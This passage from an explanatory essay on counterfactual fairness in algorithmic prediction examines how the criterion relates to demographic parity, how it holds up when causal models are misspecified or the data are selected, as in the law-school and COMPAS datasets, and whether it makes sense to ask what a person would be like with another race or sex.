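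Anthis and Veitch tested the scheme on US census income records, for which they invented a protected attribute and artificially added each kind of bias. The table gives the difference between groups for a predictor designed to be counterfactually fair.

| Bias in the data | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
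| Selection on the features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, only the matching criterion is close to zero. An auditor who applied demographic parity to the second or third dataset would wrongly reject a fair predictor.

Anthis and Veitch state these matches as "if and only if", and suggest using existing tools for group criteria to enforce counterfactual fairness. The "if" half needs an assumption called faithfulness, which excludes causal effects that happen to cancel out exactly. They also assume that nothing in the model causes A, and that the features A affects carry no further information about the outcome once A and the unaffected features are known. Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption about natural processes, but training an algorithm to satisfy parity favors the cancellations that faithfulness excludes. The school that admits scores of 0 and 4 satisfies parity through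 such a cancellation. The experiment doesn't address this problem, since it only checks whether a counterfactually fair predictor meets the group criteria, not whether a predictor that meets them is counterfactually fair. The matches are therefore safer for detecting unfairness than for training a fair predictor.

### Parity among people who are alike

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, counterfactual fairness amounts to parity among people with the same value of a latent variable V, such as ability. The paper identifies this as what ordinary parity lacks. If V has the same distribution in every group, parity at each level of V adds up to parity overall. But overall parity doesn't guarantee parity at each level, because a predictor can favour one group at high V and the other at low V. For example, the school that admits scores of 0 and 4 admits only the advantaged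 group among applicants with U = 3, and only the disadvantaged group among those with U = 0.

The paper includes a simulation designed to distinguish the two requirements. In it, a feature X rises with V in one group and falls with V in the other. A method that enforces overall parity pairs high values of X in one group with high values in the other, so it treats the most able members of one group like the least able members of the other. This method achieved parity but left a quarter of the original unfairness among people with the same V. The paper's method removed all of that unfairness but had a larger error. The two requirements differed less on the law-school data, where the parity method cut the overall difference between black and white students to 0.5% of its original size and left 8.8% of the unfairness among students of equal ability.

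Parity at each level of V can't replace the causal model, because V has to come from that model. The equivalence holds only as a statement about possible models, and De Lara and colleagues prove one half of it. They consider every way of matching people across two groups that leaves no one out, and treat matched people as each other's counterfactuals. If a predictor gives matched people the same prediction, it satisfies parity, even if the matching is causally wrong.

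Conversely, any predictor that satisfies demographic parity is counterfactually fair under some causal model that fits the data perfectly. Parity makes each prediction equally common in both groups, so one can pair people from different groups who have the same prediction and define them as each other's counterfactuals. In such a model for the school that admits scores of 0 and 4, an applicant who scored 0 would have scored 4 in the advantaged group, while those who scored 1, 2 or 3 would have scored the same.

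So if race is independent of the background variables, a predictor that fails demographic parity is counterfactually unfair under every causal model of the data, and a predictor that satisfies parity is counterfactually fair under at least one model. We can't tell from the predictions and group labels alone whether that model is believable.

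## What if the causal model is wrong?

Fair K and Fair Add are counterfactually fair only if their causal models are right. A 2017 NeurIPS reviewer of *Counterfactual Fairness* warned that the method's conclusions were unlikely to hold when its strong assumptions fail, and asked for experiments that violate them. The reviewer named errors in the recorded data and causal effects that differ from person to person as realistic problems, and also raised selection bias. Kusner and colleagues left such tests to later work, noting that there are many ways to do them.

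### What no data can test

Some parts of a causal model are testable. The Level 3 model implies that the LSAT error term is independent of race, and Rosenblatt and Witter's fit contradicted this. Experiments can test claims about the average effects of causes that people can manipulate. But Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable" even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations produce the same data. They call models that have passed the available tests "provisional and prone to modifications", since someone may, for example, later measure a hidden variable and get results that contradict the model.

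In an earlier example, half of the applicants with A = 0 and three quarters of those with A = 1 reached the pass mark. Suppose an experimenter could assign people to the two groups at random and found the same pass rates. At least two models would fit:

| Type of applicant | Share in model 1 | Share in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in either group | 50% | 25% |
| Passes only if A = 1 | 25% | 50% |
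| Passes only if A = 0 | 0% | 25% |
| Fails in either group | 25% | 0% |

Under model 1, X = A + U, and half of the applicants who fail with A = 0 would have passed with A = 1. Under model 2, all of them would have passed. As in Silva's correlation example, the experiment can't provide evidence for one model over the other.

### Nearly fair in several worlds

If experts disagree about the causal model, a school can try to make predictions that are fair under several models at once. *When Worlds Collide* (2017), by the same four authors as *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a way to do this.

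Requiring exact fairness in every model is usually too strict. Suppose two experts disagree about whether a student who scored above her own group's average would have scored above or below average in the other group, as in the earlier pair of models that fit the same data. A predictor that is fair under both models can use how unusual a score is for the student's group, but not whether it is high or low. If a third expert thinks that her distance from the average would have been a fresh random draw, a predictor must give every student the same prediction to be fair under all three models.

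Russell and colleagues therefore allow a small difference. Where the model determines a person's counterfactual features exactly, a predictor f is (ε, 0)-approximately counterfactually fair if, for every person and every other group a′,

|f(x_{A←a}, a) − f(x_{A←a′}, a′)| ≤ ε.

Where the model gives only a distribution over counterfactual features, the difference may exceed ε with probability at most δ:

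P( |f(X_{A←a}, a) − f(X_{A←a′}, a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With both ε and δ at zero, this is the stricter version of counterfactual fairness described earlier.

Training penalises the counterfactual gap, as in the methods described earlier, but with one term for each model j. It minimises

average prediction error + λ × Σⱼ average of max(0, gapⱼ − ε),

so a gap smaller than ε costs nothing. The designer raises λ until the predictor meets the requirement. The causal models are needed only during training, so the school doesn't have to infer background variables for new applicants.

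In the invented law-school example, the additive model says that race lowers every black applicant's LSAT score by 7 points, and Fair Add cancels this exactly. Suppose a rival model has race lowering LSAT scores in proportion, from 37 to 30 on average. A black applicant who scored 36 would then have scored 44.4 had she been white, 1.4 points more than Fair Add allows for. With the LSAT weight of 0.05, her prediction would have been 0.07 higher. That difference is within the tolerance of ε = 0.1, so the prediction is acceptable under both models. An applicant who scored 20 would have scored only 24.7, and her prediction would have been 0.12 lower. That exceeds the tolerance by 0.02, so training would adjust the weights.

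Russell and colleagues considered averaging over the models instead, weighting each by its probability. They rejected this because the averaged prediction could be badly unfair under some of the models, or even all of them.

Their law-school test used only black and white students and two models, Level 2 and Level 3 from the 2017 paper. They trained linear predictors and averaged the test error over five runs. The error rose as they reduced ε, and changing δ between 0.1 and 0.5 altered the trade-off further. They plotted these results alongside those of an ordinary predictor and a constant one.

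The test is weaker than the definition because the requirement had to hold for only 95% of individuals, and the other 5% could come mostly from the smaller group. Both models also assume that race shares no hidden cause with the scores. If that assumption is false, satisfying both models doesn't guarantee that a predictor is counterfactually fair.

One conference reviewer of *When Worlds Collide* objected that the method still needs a list of fully specified models, and that algorithms for discovering causal graphs can't supply their equations. Another asked for tests with many more models.

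### A missed common cause

Suppose private tutoring raises both a student's GPA and her LSAT score, but the model leaves tutoring out. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, including Kusner and Silva, studied this kind of mistake in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019). Their procedure compares two models of the law-school data.

1. Fit Model A, in which race affects GPA, race and GPA both affect LSAT, and the two error terms are independent. Train a predictor of first-year grades on those error terms.
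2. Fit Model B, which has the same arrows but a fixed correlation p between the error terms. This correlation stands for the missed common cause.
3. Use Model B to calculate each student's scores in the other racial group.
4. Put these scores through Model A's equations to get new error terms, and predict again.
5. Average the squared difference between the two predictions. This is the counterfactual unfairness.

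p can't be determined from the data, so the procedure repeats these steps for many values of p. Experts can then judge whether there could plausibly be a common cause strong enough to produce unacceptable unfairness. With two scores, the worst case is at the largest correlation allowed. With more scores, a computer has to search for the worst case, because some combinations of correlations are impossible. For example, one error term can't have a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others that are uncorrelated with each other.

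On the law-school data, unfairness rose quickly as the correlation p moved away from zero, increased gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then jumped again. Negative correlations produced less unfairness than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspected that a small misspecification caused the first jump and that numerical instability caused the second. At every p, the fair predictor was less unfair than two ordinary predictors, one with race as an input and one without.

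That comparison doesn't measure all the predictors in the same way. Kilbertus and colleagues measured how far the ordinary predictors' predictions were from the fair predictor's, not how much they would change with a student's race. A predictor that added one point to every fair prediction would count as unfair on this measure, even though race would make no difference to its predictions.

The curve is also doubtful evidence about common causes. If the true error terms, e_G and e_L, are correlated, Model A attributes part of e_L to GPA, and its LSAT residual becomes e_L − c·e_G, where c depends on p. This residual is the wrong error term, but race affects neither e_L nor e_G, so by Lemma 1 a predictor built from e_G and the residual is still counterfactually fair under Model B. If the equations are flexible enough and the fit is exact, the unfairness should be zero at every p. The polynomial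 equations in the study are flexible enough, so the reported unfairness probably comes from the penalty on large coefficients or from numerical error. The 2017 Level 3 model already allowed the error terms to be correlated.

A common cause of *race and the scores* would be a bigger problem. Family wealth, for example, may differ between racial groups without being an effect of the applicant's own race. Suppose that race causes only 4 of the 7 LSAT points in the earlier example and family wealth causes the other 3. The black woman who scored 34 would then have scored 38, not 41, if she had been white. Fair Add would subtract the white women's average of 37 from 38 and get an error term of 1 instead of 4. Her prediction as a white woman would therefore have been 0.27 instead of 0.42, so Fair Add is unfair by 0.15. Model B doesn't cover this case, because it correlates only the error terms of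 the scores.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

Another response is to keep only the assumptions one is willing to defend and calculate the range of answers they allow. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. In *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) considered the case where the causal graph is known, the equations are not, and there are no hidden common causes. They showed that the counterfactual prediction is then unidentifiable exactly when the evidence about the person includes a mediator.

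Definition 5 uses all of a person's features as evidence. In the law-school example, these include LSAT and GPA, both mediators, so the graph and the data aren't enough to determine whether a predictor based on them is fair to a given applicant. In *PC-Fairness*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) call identifiability "a critical barrier" to using causal definitions of fairness in practice.

Wu, Zhang and Wu get their bounds by replacing the unknown mediator with its most and least favourable values. If the school in the pass-mark example gives a favourable prediction to 90% of those who pass and 20% of those who fail, whatever their group, an applicant with A = 0 who failed has a 20% chance of a favourable prediction. If she had been in the other group, she might have passed or failed, so her chance would have been between 20% and 90%.

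This range is wider than necessary because it ignores the pass rates. In any model that fits those rates, at least half of the failing applicants would have passed in the other group, so her chance would have been at least 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%. Unlike the wider range, the tighter range of 55% to 90% proves that the school's predictor is unfair to such applicants.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the bounds to cases where the direction of some arrows is also unknown. It takes the worst case over the sets of features that the protected attribute might affect. Both studies tested their bounds on artificial data with known answers, and each covered four kinds of person. The table gives the change in the probability of a favourable outcome when the protected attribute changes. The last column applies a tolerance of 0.05, which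 both studies used when building fair predictors.

| Study | True change | Bounds | Verdict from the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Zhang and Wu | 0.328 | 0.105 to 0.399 | unfair |
| Wu, Zhang and Wu | 0.467 | 0.177 to 0.471 | unfair |
| Wu, Zhang and Wu | −0.038 | −0.082 to 0.147 | undecided |
| Wu, Zhang and Wu | 0.145 | 0.145 to 0.374 | unfair |
| Su and colleagues | 0.186 | 0.173 to 0.446 | unfair |
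| Su and colleagues | −0.055 | −0.098 to 0.188 | undecided |
| Su and colleagues | 0.211 | −0.023 to 0.232 | undecided |
| Su and colleagues | 0.146 | −0.102 to 0.197 | undecided |

All the bounds contain the true value, but they are 23 to 30 percentage points wide. They were conclusive in three of four cases when the graph was known, but in only one when it was partly known. With the partly known graph, they also missed two large effects.

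#### The COMPAS intervals

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, also allow hidden common causes. Their program draws thousands of complete models that fit the data and the causal graph, calculates the answer under each, and reports the range of the middle 95% of answers. They applied it to data from the news organisation ProPublica on COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

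The table shows how much more or less likely a defendant would have been to get a high score (above 5 out of 10) if their age or sex had been different.

| Change | Charge | Prior offences | 95% interval, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 to over 30 | misdemeanour | more than 2 | +3 to +37 |
| Under 30 to over 30 | felony | more than 2 | +1 to +25 |
| Female to male | misdemeanour | 2 or fewer | +8 to +47 |
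| Female to male | felony | 2 or fewer | −6 to +31 |
| Female to male | misdemeanour | more than 2 | −36 to +7 |
| Female to male | felony | more than 2 | −41 to −2 |

Four of the six intervals exclude zero, so they indicate the direction of the effect, but none is narrow enough to establish its size. An effect of 3 points would call for a very different response from a court than one of 37. The age results are also surprising, because defendants over 30 were in fact about 20 points less likely to get a high score. For younger defendants with two or fewer prior offences, the sampling didn't produce a stable estimate.

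When several models fit the data equally well, the program's starting assumptions determine how often it draws each one. So these intervals aren't worst-case bounds either. The true effect could lie outside them, and more data wouldn't necessarily correct that.

The counterfactual effect of race was exactly zero, because in the graph that Rho and colleagues used, race affects neither the score nor anything that leads to the score. They obtained this graph from a discovery algorithm and their own background knowledge. In it, the whole gap of 25 points between black defendants and others comes from hidden common causes. COMPAS therefore satisfies Definition 5 for race, although Rho and colleagues argue that the gap should still count as unfair. Russell and colleagues had used the same ProPublica data in 2017 with graphs in which race directly affects the COMPAS score and the number of prior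 offences. The answer for race thus depends on which graph one believes, and the width of the interval doesn't help one choose between them.

#### Using bounds to design a predictor

Bounds are more useful to someone designing a predictor, who can choose one whose worst-case unfairness is small. Two methods, one by Wu, Zhang and Wu and the other by Su and colleagues, adjust a finished predictor's decisions until the upper and lower bounds fall within the tolerance. On COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute, Su and colleagues reduced measured unfairness from 0.232 to 0.048, while accuracy fell from 68.3% to 65.2%. To measure unfairness on real records, however, they had to pick one graph at random from those compatible with the data and treat it as true.

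### How much of the reviewer's request has been met?

Wu, Zhang and Wu tested what happens when causal effects differ between people. They generated 100,000 artificial records from random equations and built a Level 3 predictor that assumed the protected attribute added a fixed amount to each feature. For one of the four kinds of person, changing the group would have raised the rate of favourable predictions from 0 to 100%. For another, it would have lowered the rate by 23 percentage points. The test was harsh because every recorded variable had only two values, and additive errors suit such variables badly. The failure was much smaller with LSAT scores in the proportional model above.

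Su and colleagues tested the effect of wrong arrows by removing or reversing arrows in their artificial graphs, with error rates of up to 60%. Their method lost less accuracy and fairness than two competitors, probably because it uses only the part of the graph around the protected attribute.

None of these studies tests errors in the recorded data, although Anthis and Veitch simulated measurement error as a known part of the causal structure. Random errors in GPA that are unrelated to race would make Fair Add's predictions less accurate but not less fair, since such an error is just another background variable. An error in recorded race is more serious. If the file listed the black woman with a GPA of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 34 as white, Fair Add would subtract the wrong averages and predict −0.05 instead of 0.42.

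## Does it matter that the students had already been selected?

Everyone in the law-school data had finished college, taken the LSAT, applied, been admitted and enrolled. The data leave out everyone who didn't get that far, and a person's sex or race may have affected whether they did. One reviewer of the 2017 paper by Kusner and colleagues called unmeasured selection bias "a serious threat to validity". In 2022, Fawkes and colleagues developed this concern into a mathematical argument and concluded that the causal models normally used for counterfactual fairness generally give the wrong counterfactuals for a selected group. Fawkes revised the argument in his 2025 Oxford thesis, *Data Quality in Causal Machine Learning with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*.

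### Sex as a randomised treatment

Write X(a) for the score a person would have had in group a. The usual models assume that nothing in the model causes A and that A shares no hidden cause with the scores. (Fawkes and colleagues took the 2017 paper to require this, which Silva disputes.) X(a) then depends only on background variables that are independent of A, so

X(a) ⊥ A for every a,

where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". This is ignorability. The Level 3 model implies it too, because its error terms are independent of race and sex.

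In a drug trial, random assignment justifies assuming ignorability, which means that the untreated patients would on average have looked like the treated ones if they had received the drug. In the law-school data, ignorability means that if the male students had been born female, they would all still have gone to college and taken the LSAT, and their scores would have had the same distribution as those of the women in the data. Fawkes and colleagues find this hard to believe. They point out that most men at college in the 1950s would probably not have gone if they had been born female, so they would have had no GPA.

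### How selection creates a dependence

Fawkes and colleagues focus on sex because sex at birth is close to random across a whole country, so ignorability is plausible for the whole population. It can still fail among law students. Suppose that in a population of 100 men and 100 women, sex has no effect on LSAT scores, but women are less likely to enter law school, especially if their scores are low.

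| Group | LSAT score | People | Share who enter law school | Entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Men | 40 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Women | 30 | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Women | 40 | 50 | 60% | 30 |

The average score in the population is 35 for both sexes. Among entrants it is 36.7 for men and 38.6 for women, because the women who entered were mostly high scorers. A Level 3 model fitted to the entrants would attribute this 1.9-point difference to sex. A man who scored 40 would get an error term of 3.3, and a woman who scored 40 would get 1.4. With the invented weight of 0.05 from the earlier example, her predicted first-year average (FYA) would be about 0.1 lower than his. She would also have scored 40 as a man, so the predictor designed to be fair is unfair to her. In this population, a predictor that uses the raw score is fair.

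Fawkes gives a more extreme case, in which half of all people would qualify for a course only if they were women, and the other half only if they were men. A school that admits everyone who qualifies gets women from the first half and men from the second. All its students are qualified, so its records show no effect of sex, but none of them would have qualified if they had been the other sex.

### When is selection harmless?

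Take the people in one group who share the same features. Let p be their chance of being in the data, and p′ the chance they would have had in the other group. Let r and r′ be the average chances in their own group and in the other one. Fawkes and colleagues prove that if ignorability holds in the whole population, it survives selection exactly when

p / r = p′ / r′

for every pair of groups and every set of features that occurs in the first. In other words, changing these people's group must leave their chance of selection, relative to the group average, as it was.

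In the invented population, men who score 40 enter at 80/60 = 1.33 times the average rate for men. As women, they would have entered at 60/35 = 1.71 times the average rate for women, so the condition fails. If the entry rates for women were 20% and 40%, half those for men, the condition would hold, and two thirds of the entrants of each sex would score 40. Discouraging women from studying law therefore doesn't distort the model if it lowers the entry rate by the same proportion for women of all abilities.

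Fawkes and colleagues say that anyone using such a model should justify one of three claims: that there was no selection, that selection didn't depend directly on the protected attribute or on people's potential features, or that the effects of selection cancel exactly, as the equation requires. A census would satisfy the first claim and a random sample the second. A group of law students is neither, and Fawkes and colleagues see no obvious reason to expect exact cancellation.

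#### A test that data can fail

Nobody can observe p′, but the condition implies a limit on p, which can be measured. Since p′ can't exceed 1, rearranging the equation gives

p ≤ r / r′.

For example, suppose women enter the data at half the rate of men. If any category of women enters with a probability above one half, no model of the usual kind can have the right counterfactuals. This limit can be calculated from the shares of men and women in the data and in the population, as Fawkes and colleagues did for three datasets.

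| Data | Share of women in the data | Limit for women | Shown to exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US income records) | 33% | 0.475 | yes |
| German Credit (loan applicants) | 31% | 0.421 | no |
| Law school | 43.8% | 0.753 | no |

The Adult data contain 48,842 people from a 1994 US census database. The compilers kept everyone who met fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100. A woman in the database who met the rules had a probability of 1 of being included, far above 0.475.

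For the law-school data, Fawkes and colleagues give the limit but don't identify any group of women who exceed it. (The appendix to the thesis gives 0.789 instead, because it treats men as the majority of the US population. With the 50.9% share of women that it uses for the Adult data, the result is about 0.75.) A group would exceed the limit only if the file contained more than three quarters of the American women with a particular combination of GPA and LSAT score. That is unlikely, because the file covers only about 54% of the students who started law school that autumn. Even if every woman with those scores had started law school, the file would probably contain too few of them to exceed the limit.

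Missing students can keep the test from detecting a dependence between sex and scores. In the invented population, the limit is 35/60 = 0.58 and 60% of high-scoring women enter, so the test barely detects the dependence. If half of the entrants, chosen at random, had withheld their records, only 30% of high-scoring women would be in the data. The limit would still be 0.58, so the test would not detect the dependence, although it would be as strong as before. Fawkes and colleagues warn that staying below the limit is not good evidence for a model. Their case against the law-school models rests on how people come to apply to law school, and no test result confirms it.

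### What a fair predictor still guarantees

When selection breaks ignorability, the background variables in a correct model depend on A. If ignorability holds, a researcher knows that the men as a group would have scored like the women in the data had they been women, but not which score each man would have had. Without ignorability, the group's scores are unknown too, and data on the selected people alone can't show how strong the dependence is. The same problem affects path-specific fairness, since the usual results for measuring effects along separate routes assume independent error terms. Fawkes and colleagues point out that two well-known studies of path-specific fairness, including the one by Nabi and Shpitser, used the Adult data, which fail the test.

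A predictor can be counterfactually fair under a model that assumes ignorability even when no such model has the right counterfactuals. Fawkes and colleagues show, with essentially the three-step proof given earlier, that such a predictor is guaranteed only demographic parity among the people in the data. They also prove that all truly fair predictors satisfy parity in the data if and only if ignorability still holds after selection. In the invented population, the raw score is a fair predictor, but it fails parity because the women who entered have a higher average, and removing that difference makes the predictor unfair.

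The size of the resulting unfairness doesn't follow from the theorem. It was 0.1 in the invented population, about a tenth of a standard deviation of FYA. It could be larger or smaller in the real data, and Fawkes and colleagues don't estimate it.

They also consider two other readings of the model's counterfactuals. The counterfactuals might describe only people who would have entered law school as either sex, but nobody can identify those people, just as nobody in a medical trial can tell which patients would have survived both with and without the treatment. Or the model might change a person's sex only at the moment of application. GPA and LSAT were already fixed by then, so they should stay the same, and there would be no reason to correct them. A school that ignored sex would then pass, as it would under the Carson test.

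### The disabled applicant

Fawkes and colleagues also describe an applicant with a disability that halves the time she can study each day. If she still earns a GPA and an LSAT score good enough to apply to law school, she is probably exceptional and would have done very well without the disability. But a model with ignorability compares her with the other disabled applicants, who are also exceptional. If she is average among them, the model predicts that she would have been an average applicant without the disability.

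Silva agrees that selection bias is extremely important, and thinks the paper could have gone further, because the selection process may also change between training a predictor and using it. But he was "puzzled" by this example. He considers two candidates with the same score x, one disabled and one not, and a predictor that adds up the scores a person would have with and without the disability, giving each a positive weight. Because the disability never raises anyone's score, the disabled candidate would have scored at least x without it, and the other candidate at most x with it. The disabled candidate's prediction must therefore be at least as high as the other's.

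This shows who ranks higher, but not by how much. Suppose that, without the disability, equal numbers of people in each group would score 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45. Suppose also that the disability lowers a person's score by 10, and that only people who score 30 or more apply. The non-disabled applicants then score 30, 35, 40 and 45, averaging 37.5. The disabled applicants, who would otherwise have scored 40 or 45, score 30 and 35, averaging 32.5. A model fitted to the applicants estimates the effect of the disability as 5 points, half its true size.

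The table applies Silva's predictor, with a weight of one half on each score, to two candidates who both scored 35.

| Candidate | Model | Score with the disability | Score without it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | true | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| Not disabled | true | 25 | 35 | 30 |
| Disabled | fitted to applicants | 35 | 40 | 37.5 |
| Not disabled | fitted to applicants | 30 | 35 | 32.5 |

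The disabled candidate ranks higher under both models, as Silva says, but the fitted model gives her an advantage of 5 points when it should be 10. If places are limited, she could lose one to a non-disabled candidate who scored 42. His reply works as a defence of the definition, because the true model gives her full credit, but it doesn't answer the complaint about models fitted to people who have already overcome the obstacle. Even her higher rank under the fitted model depends on building in the assumption that the disability never raises scores. In the earlier example about sex, the fitted model had no such restriction and ranked women below men with the same score.

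Later grades are a poor guide to how much credit a student deserves if a disability lowered her LSAT score. She still has the disability in her first year of law school, so her first-year average (FYA) doesn't necessarily show how well she could have done without it. *A Forked River Runs Through Law School* found that academic differences linked to disability grew during law school in this cohort.

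### How law schools chose this cohort

Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of their formal analysis because they don't accept ignorability for race even in the whole population. A child's race is correlated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. Selection into law school adds to that problem, and in this cohort it depended on race as well as scores.

Wightman (1997), in *The Threat to Diversity in Legal Education*, studied the applicants of 1990–91 and the students who started in autumn 1991. She found that admission by LSAT and GPA alone would have sharply increased the number of minority applicants rejected by every school. By her calculation, only about a fifth of the 3,435 black applicants who were accepted would have got into the same schools on those two numbers. Rothstein and Yoon (2008), in *Affirmative Action in Law School Admissions*, also simulated race-blind admission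 and found that it would greatly reduce the number of black law students, especially at the most selective schools.

This doesn't show which way the data are biased. In the disability example, applying the same cutoff to everyone halved the apparent effect. If the cutoff for disabled people had been 10 points lower, the two groups of entrants would have had the same distribution of potential scores, and the fitted model would have estimated the full 10-point effect. With no cutoff for disabled people, the estimate would have been 12.5 points. Race-conscious admission could likewise have brought the law-school data closer to ignorability or reversed the bias. According to the thesis, policies sometimes produce effects that offset others, although an exact balance would be a coincidence. Fair Add may therefore give black applicants too much credit or too little, and we can't tell which from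 the data.

#### Grades from different schools

Admission also determined whom each student competed with. FYA appears to be standardised within each school, so an average student at any school gets 0. Wightman's 1998 study sorted the law schools into six clusters by size, cost, selectivity and student make-up. The clusters' average LSAT scores ranged from about 29 to 42. If each LSAT point is worth 0.05 on a common grading scale, as in the invented example, an average student in the top cluster would be about 0.64 ahead of an average student in the bottom one, a difference that standardising removes.

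Wightman corrected for differences between schools in her analysis of final grades. She predicted every student's standardised grade from LSAT and college GPA, averaged the predictions for each school, and added that average to the grades of all its students. If a school's average prediction was −0.2, she subtracted 0.2 from every grade there. The correction is probably too small, because she estimated how much grades rise with each LSAT point from grades that no longer reflected differences between schools.

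The 2017 models have no variable for the school. If a black student attends a more selective school than a white student with the same scores, the same quality of work may earn her a lower FYA, and the models would count this as an effect of race. Full's predictions would include that effect. Fair Add's wouldn't, because its second regression uses only error terms from which average racial differences have been removed. But Fair Add will tend to give LSAT scores too little weight, because after grades are standardised, a point on the LSAT predicts a smaller difference in FYA across the whole dataset than among students at the same school.

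## Does it make sense to ask what someone would be like with another race or sex?

Every calculation so far has changed an applicant's race and rerun the equations. Some statisticians, lawyers and philosophers doubt that this means anything, for three reasons. Nobody can change a person's race, so perhaps race isn't a cause. Race may also consist partly of things that appear in the model as its effects, such as poorer schooling. And "if she had been white" may have no definite meaning until somebody decides what race is and which other facts about her stay the same.

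### No causation without manipulation

The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which Holland defended in a 1986 article. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, describe it as a rule that data support a causal conclusion only if there is a manipulation that an experimenter could specify and carry out. A doctor can give a patient a drug or withhold it, but nobody can change a law-school applicant's race, so the rule forbids the arrow from race to LSAT.

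Pearl and others reject the rule because something can be a cause even if people can't change it. Clark and Madelyn Glymour took the same side in a 2014 commentary, "Race and Sex Are Causes". Kusner and colleagues cite it for the view that calling an outcome unfair depends on there being plausible causal chains from race to that outcome.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, repeat the philosopher Naftali Weinberger's comparison with smoking. Researchers aren't allowed to make people smoke, but they have learned what smoking does by comparing smokers with similar non-smokers. This is only a partial answer, because it's clear what making someone smoke would involve, but unclear what the equivalent experiment for race would be.

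Kusner and colleagues regard race as a label for a complex set of events, and an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific interventions. Each of these may be feasible alone, even if nobody could carry out all of them together. In one field experiment, researchers randomly assigned names to CVs and sent them to employers. CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more calls than those with black-sounding names. Kusner and colleagues interpret such experiments as interventions on one aspect of race, namely how other people perceive it.

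This explains how race can be a cause, but a name experiment doesn't test the effects of race that the law-school study models. Changing the name on an application leaves the LSAT score and GPA unchanged, so it shows only whether a school treats applicants with the same scores differently, which is the Carson question. The arrow from race to LSAT stands for influences that build up over an applicant's whole life. Kusner and colleagues don't list the interventions that their race variable abbreviates. What an applicant would be like with another race depends on which interventions they mean, just as the earlier answer about sex depended on whether it changed at birth or only at the time of application.

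In a 2024 footnote, Silva used the phrase "old favorite zombie" for the argument that no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause, because race has many aspects and no single intervention obviously controls them all. He is right that the conclusion doesn't follow, since an aspect such as a name can have effects even if no one can change race as a whole. He also quotes a textbook's remark that many of the statisticians who deny that race is a cause have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that race affects SAT scores. That may explain why some of them hold the view, but it isn't evidence that the view is wrong.

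A structural causal model yields counterfactuals for all its variables, including those nobody can change, so the manipulation rule doesn't refute the definition. But the rule does point to a real weakness, because no experiment could test the arrow from race to LSAT as a whole.

### Is poorer schooling an effect of race or part of it?

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor and sociologist, made a different objection in a 2018 article. She criticized the idea that discrimination is any difference in treatment that results from changing a person's race while everything else stays the same. In her view, this idea treats race as a surface feature that one could swap on an otherwise identical person. She named the article after a television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy, made up as a white man, discovers how white people treat one another.

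Hu and Kohler-Hausmann directed the objection at causal graphs. A causal model is modular if each equation describes a separate mechanism, so that one could change any equation without changing the others. Every intervention relies on modularity, because it replaces one variable's equation and keeps the rest.

Modularity makes sense for causes and effects, which exist independently of each other. A thrown rock breaks a window, but it would still be a rock if the window were open. A constitutive relation, by contrast, holds between a thing and what makes it what it is. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it, and removing one hydrogen atom leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties.

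Their main example is religion. Suppose a graph has an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass. If the graph is modular, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue, and Catholicism would still be the same religion with the same other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is plainly wrong, because Mass is part of what Catholicism is. Their claim is about Catholicism as a category, and they accept that an individual Catholic can stop going to Mass and remain a Catholic.

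They apply the same reasoning to sex. In Pearl's graph of the Berkeley admissions data, sex affects admission directly and through the applicant's choice of department. Setting aside the second effect means asking how the university would treat women if men and women applied to mathematics at the same rate. But they argue that part of what sex means in our society is that mathematics is "a male-y thing". If that changed, admissions officers might see women differently, and the direct effect might change too.

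The law-school graph raises the same problem. In the invented example, black applicants score 7 points lower on the LSAT on average. Suppose that attending an underfunded school lowers a score by 5 points, and that 80% of black applicants and 20% of white applicants attended one. Schooling then accounts for 3 of the 7 points (5 × (0.8 − 0.2)), and other influences of race account for 4. In a modular model, giving everyone the same schools would remove the 3 points and leave the 4. But if poorer schooling is part of what it is to be black in the United States, there is no reason to expect the 4 points to stay the same. Teachers, employers and the students themselves might treat race differently, and the 4 points could become 2 or 0. The arrow from race to LSAT would then not be an ordinary causal arrow, because part of what it describes would be part of race itself.

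To argue that schooling is part of race and not just an effect of it, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask the reader to imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This would be irrational and perhaps wrong, but not in the way that sex discrimination is wrong, because earlobes have no social meaning. They conclude that there must be more to the groups we worry about than a shared physical trait. The example shows that social patterns explain why sex discrimination matters, but not that those patterns are part of sex, since a trait could also matter morally because of its many effects.

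### How much of this reaches the definition?

The objection is most serious for path-specific fairness, which has to separate the 3 points from the 4 because it may forbid one and allow the other. Definition 5 doesn't need that separation, because schooling changes with race whether it is an effect of race or part of it, and a fair predictor has to cancel all 7 points. Definition 5 also concerns one applicant at a time. If a single applicant had been white in an otherwise unchanged American society, being black would still mean what it means now.

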